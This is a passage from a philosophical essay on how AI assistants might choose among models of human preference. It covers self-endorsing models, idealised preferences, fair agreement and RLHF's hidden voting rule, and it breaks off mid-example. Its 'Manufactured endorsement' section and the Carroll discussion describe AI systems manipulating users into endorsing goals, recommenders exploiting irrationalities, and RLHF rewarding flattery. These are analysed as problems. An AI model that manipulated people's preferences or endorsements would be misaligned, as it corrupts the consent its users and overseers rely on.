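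Steiner credits Armstrong with most of these ideas and disagrees mainly about the procedure. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares the agenda to early image recognition, in which engineers designed features by hand until much larger models with almost no hand-designed features outperformed their systems. Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty lies in eliciting partial preferences, since the machine may need to work out which mental model the person was using when she answered. Steiner adds that people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Armstrong's procedure repeatedly relies on such advice, gathered in separate exchanges, without a single explicit model of the person to keep the answers consistent.

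People labelled the photographs that image recognition models learned from, so the comparison with those models doesn't show that a large enough model could do without assumptions. The complaint about people's advice is stronger, but it also counts against Steiner, because he too wants people's wishes to shape the model. His list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit those wishes and how to turn them into changes in the learning procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and they conclude that a machine can't simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality. The choice of a model based on such an answer could therefore depend on the accident of question order.

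### Two models that endorse themselves

A machine that asks Marek how he wants to be modelled already needs a model to interpret his answers. Steiner accepts this circularity: "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." That would be reasonable if every sensible starting model led to the same result, but different starting models may lead to different results.

Suppose Marek's assistant has a switch that controls what it does when his orders conflict with his earlier plans. The assistant follows the plan if the switch is set to "plans" and the order if it is set to "orders". Whenever the assistant asks him on a quiet evening, Marek tells it to leave the switch at "plans". But his orders have conflicted with his plans thirty times, over cigarettes, bedtimes and spending, and twenty-seven of those times he moved the switch to "orders".

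A model based on stated plans treats what he says on quiet evenings as what he wants. Under this model, he wants the assistant to judge him by his plans, and the twenty-seven flips count as weakness.

Suppose a man says he wants quiet evenings but habitually spends them otherwise. A model that infers preferences from habits treats what he keeps doing as what he wants. It implies that he wants the assistant to judge him by his habits, and it treats his stated wish for quiet evenings as the kind of thing people say to sound sensible.

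Let F(m) be the model that Marek wants the machine to use, according to model m. A model endorses itself when

F(m) = m

Both models satisfy this equation on the same record, and the evidence for either one can be explained away under the other. Thirty more conflicts of the same kind would increase confidence in the conclusions drawn from each model. Yet on the fourth day of quitting, a system using one model would refuse to order the packet, while a system using the other would order it.

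Requiring a model to endorse itself excludes some models. If Marek said on quiet evenings, "Go by what I do, not by what I say", the model that trusts his plans would imply that it should not be used. But a model that assumes people choose whatever they want least passes the test easily. If Marek objects to being modelled this way, a machine using that model will interpret his objection as a request to continue.

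### What could break the tie

The machine could start with a mixture. Let w be the weight it gives to plans, with the remaining 1 - w for habits. Suppose that Marek's statements, taken alone, ask for a weight of 0.9 on plans, because he allows a few exceptions. His habits, taken alone, ask for 0.2. If the machine averages the two requests using its current weights, its next weight is

w′ = 0.9w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

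If a machine starts by relying only on plans, the weight it gives them falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.83 and then 0.78. If it starts by relying only on habits, the weight on plans rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.34 and then 0.44. In both cases the weight approaches two thirds, so here the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

However, if the statements imply that all the weight should go on plans, and the habits imply that it should all go on habits, the equation becomes w′ = w, and the procedure returns whatever weight it started with. Someone also has to choose to average, and under a rule that gives all the weight to whichever side is ahead, even the milder numbers lead to two different final weights, depending on the starting weight.

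A better way to choose between the models is to look for evidence that counts under both. Suppose the assistant offers to lock the switch at "plans" for a week in exchange for a small fee, and Marek pays it every Sunday for six months. This is both a stated plan and a habit, so even under the model based on habits, he habitually commits himself to his plans. The evidence could also favour the model based on habits. If he reads the log of all thirty conflicts on a quiet evening and says that he was right to change his mind each time, even the model based on plans supports following his habits in those cases.

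A commenter on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* similarly suggests that the machine should work out where the plausible interpretations disagree and ask about those cases. The reply is that people can't reliably tell an AI what they value in writing, even with prompting. That is a fair objection to relying on answers alone, but it has less force against the lock, because the lock costs Marek money every week.

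Sometimes there will be no such evidence, and the choice will have to rest on something other than Marek's meta-preferences. This could be the assistant's purpose, a view about what he would want on reflection, or a rule of caution for cases where models disagree. Armstrong uses the standard method that he supplies at the start. He says that designers should at least notice when they override someone's views about the method, though overriding them may be inevitable because most people have never thought about the question. He would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences seem terrible. That may be wise, but it relies on his own judgment of which meta-preferences are terrible.

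### Manufactured endorsement

The assistant could also break the tie by persuading Marek to endorse one of the models. If his endorsement justifies a model, a system that can produce endorsement can justify any model that suits it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems already help shape what people value and come to want. They give the example of a weekend of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan.

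In his research agenda, Armstrong expects people to reject almost any utility function that a machine presents as what they really want, partly because a machine is telling them so. He suggests involving them in constructing the function. He also suggests that, if the function is fairly safe, we might want the machine to manipulate them subtly towards it. Endorsement obtained this way would not be evidence that the function was a good one.

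Elsewhere he tries to remove the incentive to manipulate. *Reward function learning the value function* discusses a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its job is cooking or washing. If washing is easier, the robot would gain by getting its owner to choose washing. Ideally the learning process is "uninfluenceable", meaning roughly that the answer depends only on facts the robot can't change. A weaker condition, "unriggable", prevents the robot from pushing the answer in a direction of its choosing, and has many of the same benefits. Neither condition would help if an advertiser had already manipulated the owner.

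Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender to compare how often users accept recommendations with how much they benefit from them. The recommender picked one video a day from a thousand, and users were more likely to watch to the end if the video matched their preferences or exploited their irrationalities. When the system knew everything about the users, they finished about 77% of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else, at -2.4 on the paper's scale. When the system picked the videos they would most enjoy, they finished only 46% but ended up better off, at about +3. These figures follow from formulas the researchers chose, so they show that high acceptance can go with harm but not how often it does.

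*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks whose endorsement should count when the machine can change the person. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move the person between states. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

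In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a viewer conspiracy theories. He opposes this at first and scores the first one at -100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. After three, his total is +100. The original viewer would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the believer would want to be shown them even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the system offered piano lessons instead, for instance, many parents would side with the later self. So the numbers can't determine which self should count, and someone has to make a normative assumption.

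In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. The researchers compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a machine to serve such people well.

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What it permits or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Permits turning the viewer into a believer, since his later enjoyment outweighs his first objection |
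| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits almost any influence that leaves him approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds him to his first views, and permits pushing Derek into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have become without the machine | Allows for ordinary changes of mind, but gives up on helping him to improve on them, and still permits pushing Derek |
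| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that he changes only as he would have without the machine | Prevents all influence, good or bad, and often leaves the machine nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait, which pays off at once and costs trust later, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Permits whatever that version favours, even if it changes him into someone else |
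| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Permits only what no version rates below having no machine, which may be nothing |

Current systems resemble some of the riskier rows of the table. According to Carroll and colleagues, training recommenders to maximise engagement resembles optimising real-time reward. They say standard RLHF resembles optimising final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have influenced them.

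Armstrong's procedure is closest to initial reward, because it reads a person's preferences at or around a single moment. If the machine reads Marek's preferences on the first morning, it can't gain by talking him out of quitting. But it would also hold him to views that he might later abandon for good reasons. Armstrong recognises that this is a problem, since many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, but he leaves it largely unsolved.

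The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

EU_θ is the total reward that the person in state θ would expect, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine looks for one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The advantage is that nobody has to say which influences are legitimate. The drawback is that every possible version of the person gets a veto, including versions that would exist only if the machine created them. A lesson in checking sources might help the viewer, but the believer he could have become might object to it, and then the machine couldn't offer it.

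Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. A friend who helps Marek through the fourth day of quitting usually relies on something like the privileged definition. She sides with one version of him, and if he asks why, she will probably say that he would want this if he were thinking clearly.

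## Appealing to what people would want on reflection

An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information or long reflection. Marek's friend appeals to one when she says that he would want her help if he were thinking clearly. Some philosophers and AI researchers would use idealised preferences to choose a preference model. On their view, a choice is an error if the person would reject it when better informed and reasoning well, and a good model uses this test to separate the person's errors from their wants.

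One reason to look past what people want now is that they can be wrong about it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this point about simple moral relativism, under which my disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for me. My moral views could then never improve, and I would have no reason to think them over. Loeb (1995) describes two intuitions behind idealised accounts of a person's good. The first is that her good should have some connection with what motivates her, and the second is that the motives she has when she understands the facts are better than those she has when she doesn't.

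Thoma's question to the economists, why hypothetical preferences should have authority over present ones, applies here too.

### Four proposals

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is a kind of therapy. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at suitable moments, and sees which of her desires last. Nobody tells her what to value, and she uses only facts available from the science and public evidence of her day. A fear of dogs that began with one bite in childhood might fade as she thinks about all the harmless dogs she has met, but a love of music would probably last.

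In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed self would want the actual self to want, rather than what the informed self would want for itself. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a map, even if their actual self were lost and needed one. In Railton's example, a homesick traveller named Lonnie craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

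In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his simplest illustration, a man asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains the diamond he wants. Someone who instead hands him box B, where the diamond is, serves what Yudkowsky calls his volition. The full proposal goes well beyond correcting beliefs. The AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together, and it should act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky called uncertainty about where the extrapolation leads "spread", and wanted the AI to be cautious where the spread is large.

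Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried in 2012 to make such a definition precise enough for a program. He suggested taking a mathematical description of one person's brain and imagining her in a simple virtual environment with an unlimited computer. She can take as long as she likes, run copies of herself, and set up institutions to check her own thinking. The utility function she writes down at the end is, by definition, the machine's goal. The machine can reason about what she would probably write without running the simulation. Christiano did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI. A later proposal of his imagines a person in less unusual circumstances, who answers a question with the help of a machine that gives the answers she would give if she had such a machine herself.

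| Proposal | What it improves | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | How vividly and how often a person takes in the available facts | The person's own, shown by which desires survive |
| Railton | Her information, imagination and reasoning | The improved self's, as advice to the actual one |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, speed of thought, character and shared history | Improved humanity's, where its wishes agree |
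| Christiano (2012) | Time, computing power and help, for a person who starts as she is | Hers at the end of the process, with no appeal |

The proposals differ in how they relate to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem is about splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function, which Christiano's definition doesn't do. What Nora would write after a century in the virtual room is part of her behavior, so if her policy covers that situation, a machine with access to her whole policy could look up what she would write. It would still need the normative assumption that what she writes in the room has authority over what she does at seven in the morning, but that assumption is explicit and she could argue with it.

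Railton's definition doesn't have this advantage. To free Nora from errors of reasoning, somebody has to know which of her habits of thought are errors, and the theorem shows that they can't learn this from her behaviour.

In practice, a machine has to use Nora's ordinary behaviour to predict what she would do after a century in a virtual room, and nobody can check the prediction. This hardly matters for some questions. One can be fairly sure, without simulating anybody, that she would not write "smash the alarm clock", but it is much harder to predict whether she would ask the robot to move it out of reach.

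### One adviser for every life

Full-information theories, such as Railton's, need an adviser who can compare all the lives a person might lead. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, the adviser has to know what each possible first kiss would be like. The obvious way to find out is to experience them, but after a few kisses she can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone.

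One could give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all her memories at the end, so that the first kiss in each life would feel like a first kiss. But she would then have to judge each kiss while remembering thousands of lives at once, and it isn't clear that a remembered first kiss would mean the same to her as it did when it happened.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view from which we could see everything our possible lives would hold. She doubts that anyone could have such a view. Whatever lets someone feel drawn to life in a monastery may also keep them from feeling drawn to life as a stockbroker. She also denies that an adviser with this view would speak for the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who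 has been through every possible life may care about quite different things from the person she advises.

Murphy (1999) compares these worries with familiar objections to John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree on if they didn't know their own place in society. Critics replied that such people are too abstract to choose anything, and that an imaginary agreement doesn't bind real people. Murphy quotes Sobel's version, which is that full information removes limits that help give us our ability to value things.

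Rosati complains that full-information accounts tie a person to her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so an informed self who starts from all of them can consider what kind of person to become. This deals with the complaint about ideals, but it doesn't show that anyone could compare, from the inside, life in a monastery with life on a trading floor.

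The better reply for a machine is that most of its questions are much smaller than the ones Sobel and Rosati had in mind. Nora can sleep for a week with the alarm by her bed and a week with it across the room. When she compares the two weeks, she will remember both well enough and still be much the same person. The objection is strongest for choices that would change who she is, such as whether to have children. If a machine relied on her "fully informed" verdict there, it would be largely unclear what it was predicting.

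### The watch and the ice cream

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raises a different problem. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in my watch, because there is a correct time and a fresh battery makes the watch more likely to show it. But if my watch determined what time it was, whatever it showed would be correct, and I would have no reason to change the battery.

Enoch thinks that idealised theories of value are in the second position. According to these theories, Nora's informed desires make things good for her, and there is no prior fact for those desires to match, so he asks why the desires should be improved at all. One reply is that idealisation gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch answers that a great many theories could be built to do that, so a theory needs some further rationale. Another reply is that idealising is part of how we ordinarily justify our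 judgments, as when we try to imagine an option more fully before deciding. Enoch thinks we do this because we take ourselves to be finding out about values that are already there.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends idealisation, although Sobel had attacked full-information accounts fifteen years earlier. He asks how an expert would find out which ice cream somebody likes best. She would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure he was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps ensure that he reacts to the ice cream itself rather than to, say, the toothpaste he used an hour ago, and she can take them without any view about which flavour he ought to prefer.

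In the same way, Sobel argues, we give people information so that they know what an option would really be like, which is a matter of fact but not a fact about value. A desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

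This answer seems good to me as far as it goes. It explains why a machine should ignore Lonnie's request for milk, or the vegetarian's refusal of the meatless mince pie. Enoch was not persuaded. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats that these theories rarely count all our actual responses, and that they privilege some over others.

The ice-cream test also depends on an arbitrary-looking choice. The expert makes the taster equally hungry for each flavour, but must still decide how hungry. The taster might prefer chocolate on an empty stomach and lemon sorbet after dinner. If the shop sells desserts, the expert has a reason to test him after dinner, but that reason comes from the purpose of the test. The same problem arises with Marek's smoking. Suppose he knows exactly how the next cigarette will taste and what smoking will do to his lungs. He may still want it during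 a craving and want to refuse it on a quiet evening. His forecast is perfect both times, so accuracy can't determine when the machine should ask him.

Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have failed to see that it can play very different roles in a theory of a person's good. Marek's case fits this, because telling him what a cigarette will do to him is different from deciding that his calm judgment outranks his craving, and Sobel has justified only the first.

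Enoch concedes that his argument does not damage theorists who openly propose to revise the concept of value instead of describing the one we have. This concession helps AI designers. A designer who defines "what Nora wants" by what Nora would say after reflection is doing something similar, because the designer is proposing a definition for a machine to use and doesn't have to claim that people meant this all along. But the designer still has to give reasons for preferring this definition to another designer's.

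### Where the filters come from

Purification, pruning and full-information requirements all try to repair preferences by filtering out some of what a person wants or chooses. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to all such repairs, arguing that each filter relies on a value judgment from outside the preferences. A person's preferences don't determine what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable.

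Marek's reflection leaves a lot of room for choice. In many countries, cigarette packets carry photographs of diseased lungs, which Brandt's therapy could include because they are vivid and accurate. A tobacco company could answer with equally accurate films of friends smoking on a terrace after work. Someone has to decide how much time Marek spends on each. Requiring "all the relevant facts" doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what is relevant.

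Edelman and colleagues add that the same difficulty arises before any filtering. A machine could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and to pick out the few that would reveal whether someone values integrity, it must already have a concept of integrity.

They propose to build the value judgments in openly, using what they call thick models of value. These constrain what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should hold. A model might count only criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to something else, which would exclude getting rich. It might also require each change in a person's values to be an improvement that she could recognise, because it corrects an error or omission in the old value. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the other person, which explains when each should come first.

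One method of this kind, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases. In one case, ChatGPT has to advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks participants what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Asking for a verdict instead would probably produce familiar disagreements.

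The charge against the filters seems correct to me, though less damaging than it may sound. It is reasonable to assume that a person should know what is in her pie, even though this is a value judgment. But the charge does weaken the hope that idealisation could replace value judgments with psychology, as Armstrong and Mindermann also argue.

Thick models have a related difficulty with contested cases. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from addictions and passing tastes, and most people could do so for compulsive scrolling. But the two models of Marek differ over whether his impatience is a symptom or a way of living that he values. If a framework already classes his craving as an addiction, it presupposes one of the models. Otherwise, its users still need a reason to choose between them. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few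 working examples.

### Two arguments about an alarm clock

Suppose a designer has settled what information to give Nora, who sets her alarm in the evening and snoozes it in the morning. She has every relevant fact about sleep and her job, and must decide which of the two choices her robot should respect. She has only two arguments left to consider.

The argument for her evening preference is that the robot should trust the view that takes more into account. On this argument, she considers the whole next day at ten at night, but at seven in the morning she thinks only about staying in bed.

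The argument for the robot trusting her morning preference is that in the evening she is giving up somebody else's comfort, because only the person in the bed feels how unpleasant it is to get up.

Let a positive score mean that she favours the evening choice, and a negative score that she favours the morning one. She starts at 0, and either argument moves her by 3 points if she has no opinion yet. Once she has an opinion, she counts an argument against it at a third of its strength, because each argument gives her grounds for suspecting the other. (After the evening argument, the morning one sounds like the bed talking.)

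- If she hears the evening argument first, her score goes to 3 and then falls by 1, to 2. The robot moves the clock across the room.
- If she hears the morning argument first, her score goes to -3 and then rises by 1, to -2. The robot leaves the clock where she can reach it.

The two Noras have the same facts and have heard the same arguments. Thinking it over again doesn't make them agree. After a second round in the same order, their scores are 4 and -4.

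The designer could call the discounting a bias and forbid it. Nora then ends at 0 in either order, so the two orders agree but give no verdict. If the evening argument were worth 4 points instead of 3, she would end at 1 in either order. With the discounting, she would still end below zero after hearing the morning argument first, so the ban on discounting would have decided the verdict.

I think the designer would be right to forbid it, because the order of two arguments is an accident and few people would want their lives to depend on it. But discounting isn't always a mistake. A physicist is right to distrust a design for a perpetual-motion machine even before she has found the flaw. So the designer has to defend the rule, and can't do that by appealing to Nora's reflection, because the rule determines how her reflection goes.

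In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral puzzles also influenced professional philosophers' judgments. In the 2015 experiments, encouraging the philosophers to reflect did not remove the effect.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the general version of this objection in 2021. Some experiences change a person's values as well as adding information. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn her into an egoist. If she reads it as part of her reflection, she will end up thinking that it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she will go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. Being fully informed seems to require reading it. But if there is no independent truth about her values, nothing outside her can show whether the novel taught her something or damaged her.

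Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures:

- The choice could rest on something independent of the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but it leaves her conflicts unresolved. It would also require a mind so much larger than hers that she might find its wishes incomprehensible.
- It could rest on the attitudes she has now. She may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else, and her present opinions about reflection would then be beyond correction.
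- It could rest on the attitudes she would have after reflecting. That is circular, and a procedure that approves of itself is easy to find, as Marek's two self-endorsing models showed.

Adding safeguards doesn't end the difficulty. If ten copies of Nora check each step, why not a hundred, and who checks them?

The best reply, which Carlsmith partly accepts, is that most useful concepts have vague edges and different procedures may agree about a great deal. He expects, for example, that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. Someone could find an idealised self useful even if it only ruled out choices like that.

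### Discovering, making or narrowing an answer

How serious the disagreement between the two Noras is depends on what reflection is supposed to do.

If reflection discovers an answer, there was already a fact about which choice Nora wanted the robot to respect, and at least one of the two Noras is wrong about it. The choice of procedure would then not be arbitrary, because better procedures would identify that fact more accurately. But we would still have to explain what the fact consists in, which returns us to the search for the true model in psychology or the brain.

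If reflection creates Nora's preference, there is no fact about what she prefers until a procedure settles it. What she concludes under each procedure is correct by that procedure, and neither procedure is more accurate than the other. A designer who holds this view can't say "we simply did what she would want", because he helped determine what she would want by choosing the order of the arguments.

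Reflection might instead only narrow the range of models. The machine would consider many reasonable procedures for reflection and rule out whatever nearly all of them reject. This option places the fewest demands on the theory, and I think it is the best supported of the three. It is hard to imagine that sensible reflection would lead Nora to endorse the anti-greedy model, on which everything she does is a mistake, or the greedy model, on which frightening her out of eating cake does her no harm. Reflection can therefore very probably exclude both models, which simplicity couldn't do.

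It is much less likely to settle whether to move the clock. Suppose a machine could simulate a thousand courses of reflection, with the arguments in different orders, and 990 of the resulting Noras objected to smashing the clock while 550 wanted it moved. The 990 would be strong evidence for not smashing it, but the 550 would mean very little, because a different way of drawing the thousand could easily turn them into 450. Yudkowsky's rule of caution where the spread is large fits these numbers well, although leaving the clock by the bed is also a decision.

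Whether real deliberation converges is partly an empirical question, but a group that agrees after a weekend of discussion may have found better reasons or may just have tired of arguing. A better experiment would start with people who hold similar views, give each person the same arguments in a random order, and check whether their views were still similar afterwards. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so an experiment could test only a sample of the orders.

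Using language models as interviewers or as stand-ins for people would make such experiments cheaper but their results harder to interpret. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a user has a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes difficult to tell which preferences she already had and which she adopted at the system's suggestion. If a thousand people reflected with the help of the same model and reached the same conclusion, the model's influence might explain their agreement.

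Carlsmith doubts that even perfect convergence would oblige anyone to obey the result. If he learned that every procedure turned him into someone cruel, he could take this as a fact about himself and refuse to follow that person. He would rather treat his idealised selves as advisers, trust them to different degrees, and choose for himself. This is an attractive way to live, and it suits Marek, who can hear what a calmer and better-informed Marek would say and then decide.

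Appealing to reflection suits a machine less well, because the machine has to act while Marek is still deciding, and his decision may affect other people. His wife breathes the smoke, and she may reach a different conclusion on reflection.

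## Choosing a model by fair agreement

Marek's wife has a stake in which model his assistant uses, and evidence about Marek cannot show how much her view should count. When nobody can prove one model correct, the people it affects may still be able to choose one fairly. The result would resemble that of a fair election, where another candidate might have done the job as well, but the winner holds office for a reason the losers can accept.

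### Gabriel's targets and routes

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a machine could follow. They lead to different responses when Marek orders cigarettes on the fourth day of quitting.

| Target | What the machine goes by | What happens to Marek's order |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | His literal words | It places the order |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by them | It places the order and picks his usual brand |
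| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | It depends on the preference model |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | It depends on how he would reflect |
| Interests | What is objectively good for him | It refuses |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | It depends on the principles, which may give weight to his wife's lungs |

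Gabriel thinks instructions, intentions and revealed preferences are inadequate by themselves. For instance, people who have had little may have learned to want little, so a machine that follows their behaviour would help keep them deprived. Interests are a better guide, but they don't settle conflicts between people. He prefers values, specifically principles that can combine several targets. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let Marek smoke on the balcony but not beside his wife.

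Somebody still has to choose the principles. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory, which makes alignment "political not metaphysical". Even a person who had found the true theory, he argues, could not reliably convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into machines would therefore mean imposing it on them. He suggests three ways to find fair principles.

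An overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles among people who have different reasons for accepting them. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have defended. Rights against violence have wide support but give a machine little guidance, and the rights that would guide it more, such as a right to health care, have less support. He also discusses a review of 84 codes of AI ethics by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on five principles, including fairness and avoiding harm. But the principles were interpreted differently from code to code, and companies had written the largest share. An assistant can't work out from a rule to avoid harm whether refusing Marek's order would harm him.

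Rawls put the people in his imaginary agreement behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own beliefs and their place in society from them. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off most. People who didn't know whether they would be a smoker, his wife or a tobacco shareholder would be unlikely to choose a model that treats the first day of quitting as a good time to offer a discount on cigarettes. They might still disagree about whether a craving is a lapse, because not knowing who they are wouldn't tell them anything about cravings.

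Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's views into one decision. A machine could add up preferences continuously, or people could debate and vote on the machine's principles. Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness. But voting has one advantage over the veil of ignorance, because people actually endorse the outcome.

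Gabriel later developed this view with Geoff Keeling. According to an abstract of their account on Oxford Talks, fair processes are central because the operation of an AI system has to be justifiable to the people it affects.

### How much democracy can justify

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine why giving everyone affected a say should justify a choice. They compare democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts on ethics decide.

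Steingrüber and Baum's reconstruction starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what an AI system should do, whether there is a correct answer, and how anyone could find it. So nobody can justify the system's rules by showing that they are correct, which leaves what they call a "justificatory gap". Advocates of a democratic approach hope to fill it with a political justification, in which the rules are legitimate because everyone they affect had a say. The same gap arises in choosing between preference models that fit the evidence equally well.

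Some democrats argue that voting produces better results. They can appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters rarely meet these conditions, and that the theorem could also support using a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but part of the case for democracy was doubt about whether one exists.

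They find an argument from coercion more promising. If an assistant refuses to buy meat because of somebody else's principles, its user is living under standards she doesn't accept. To turn this into a case for democracy over expertise, democrats have to show that

- an AI system's rules can coerce its users;
- such coercion would be unjustified;
- a democratic procedure could justify it;
- experts could not prevent it in some other way.

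Steingrüber and Baum see difficulties with all four. A vegan supermarket coerces nobody if there is another shop nearby, and Marek can ignore his assistant's refusal if another app will take the order. Experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose between differently aligned systems. They might also justify their rules by weighting rival moral theories by their plausibility. Supporters of a democratic approach may find that everyone agrees on too little to regulate a machine, and adding stronger rules again risks coercion.

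On this account, democracy only partly settles the choice of model. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, at least in some settings, and adding safeguards against monopolies. This approach seems right for a shopping app, but the case for a vote gets stronger as one assistant becomes the only practical way to shop, bank or see a doctor.

### The voting rule inside the fitted model

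*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the MINT research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their conclusion that RLHF gives controversial outputs neither enough evidential support nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum call this kind of criticism a misunderstanding. They say that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a machine, and that either experts or the public could choose those norms.

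The division is less clean than that, because the technique also decides how to combine people's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's answer but that the software doesn't take into account, such as who she is. They prove that standard fitting under the Boltzmann rule then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option:

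Borda(y) = average over z of P(y over z)

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the ideal case of unlimited data and a separate score r for every answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

average over z of 1/(1 + exp(-(r(y) - r(z)))) = Borda(y)

The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count gets the higher score.

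With only two answers, this is a majority vote. Suppose that 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10, and that everyone picks the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted model puts it ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The average values point the other way:

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

If the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10, B's average would be 0.4 and A would be ahead on both counts, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

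This doesn't show that B should win, because the figure of 10 is meaningful only if one person's units are comparable with another's. If everybody's values ran from 0 to 1, A would lead by 0.6 to 0.4. In the main example given by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say little about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. The average would do better than the vote there, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, proposes respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This helps only if one can tell a strong claim from a strong desire. The poorer students have both, but someone who is furious about a mild joke may have only the desire.

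The 60 to 40 split also depends on people choosing without error. If they all followed the Boltzmann rule with b = 1, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time, the second would almost never pick it, and B would win by 56 to 44. People make more mistakes when they care less, so mistakes carry a little information about the intensity of their preferences. But halving B's value to the second group from 10 to 5 would halve its average value while changing its share of the comparisons by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

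Adding a third answer can change the winner. Suppose again that people choose without error, and that the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

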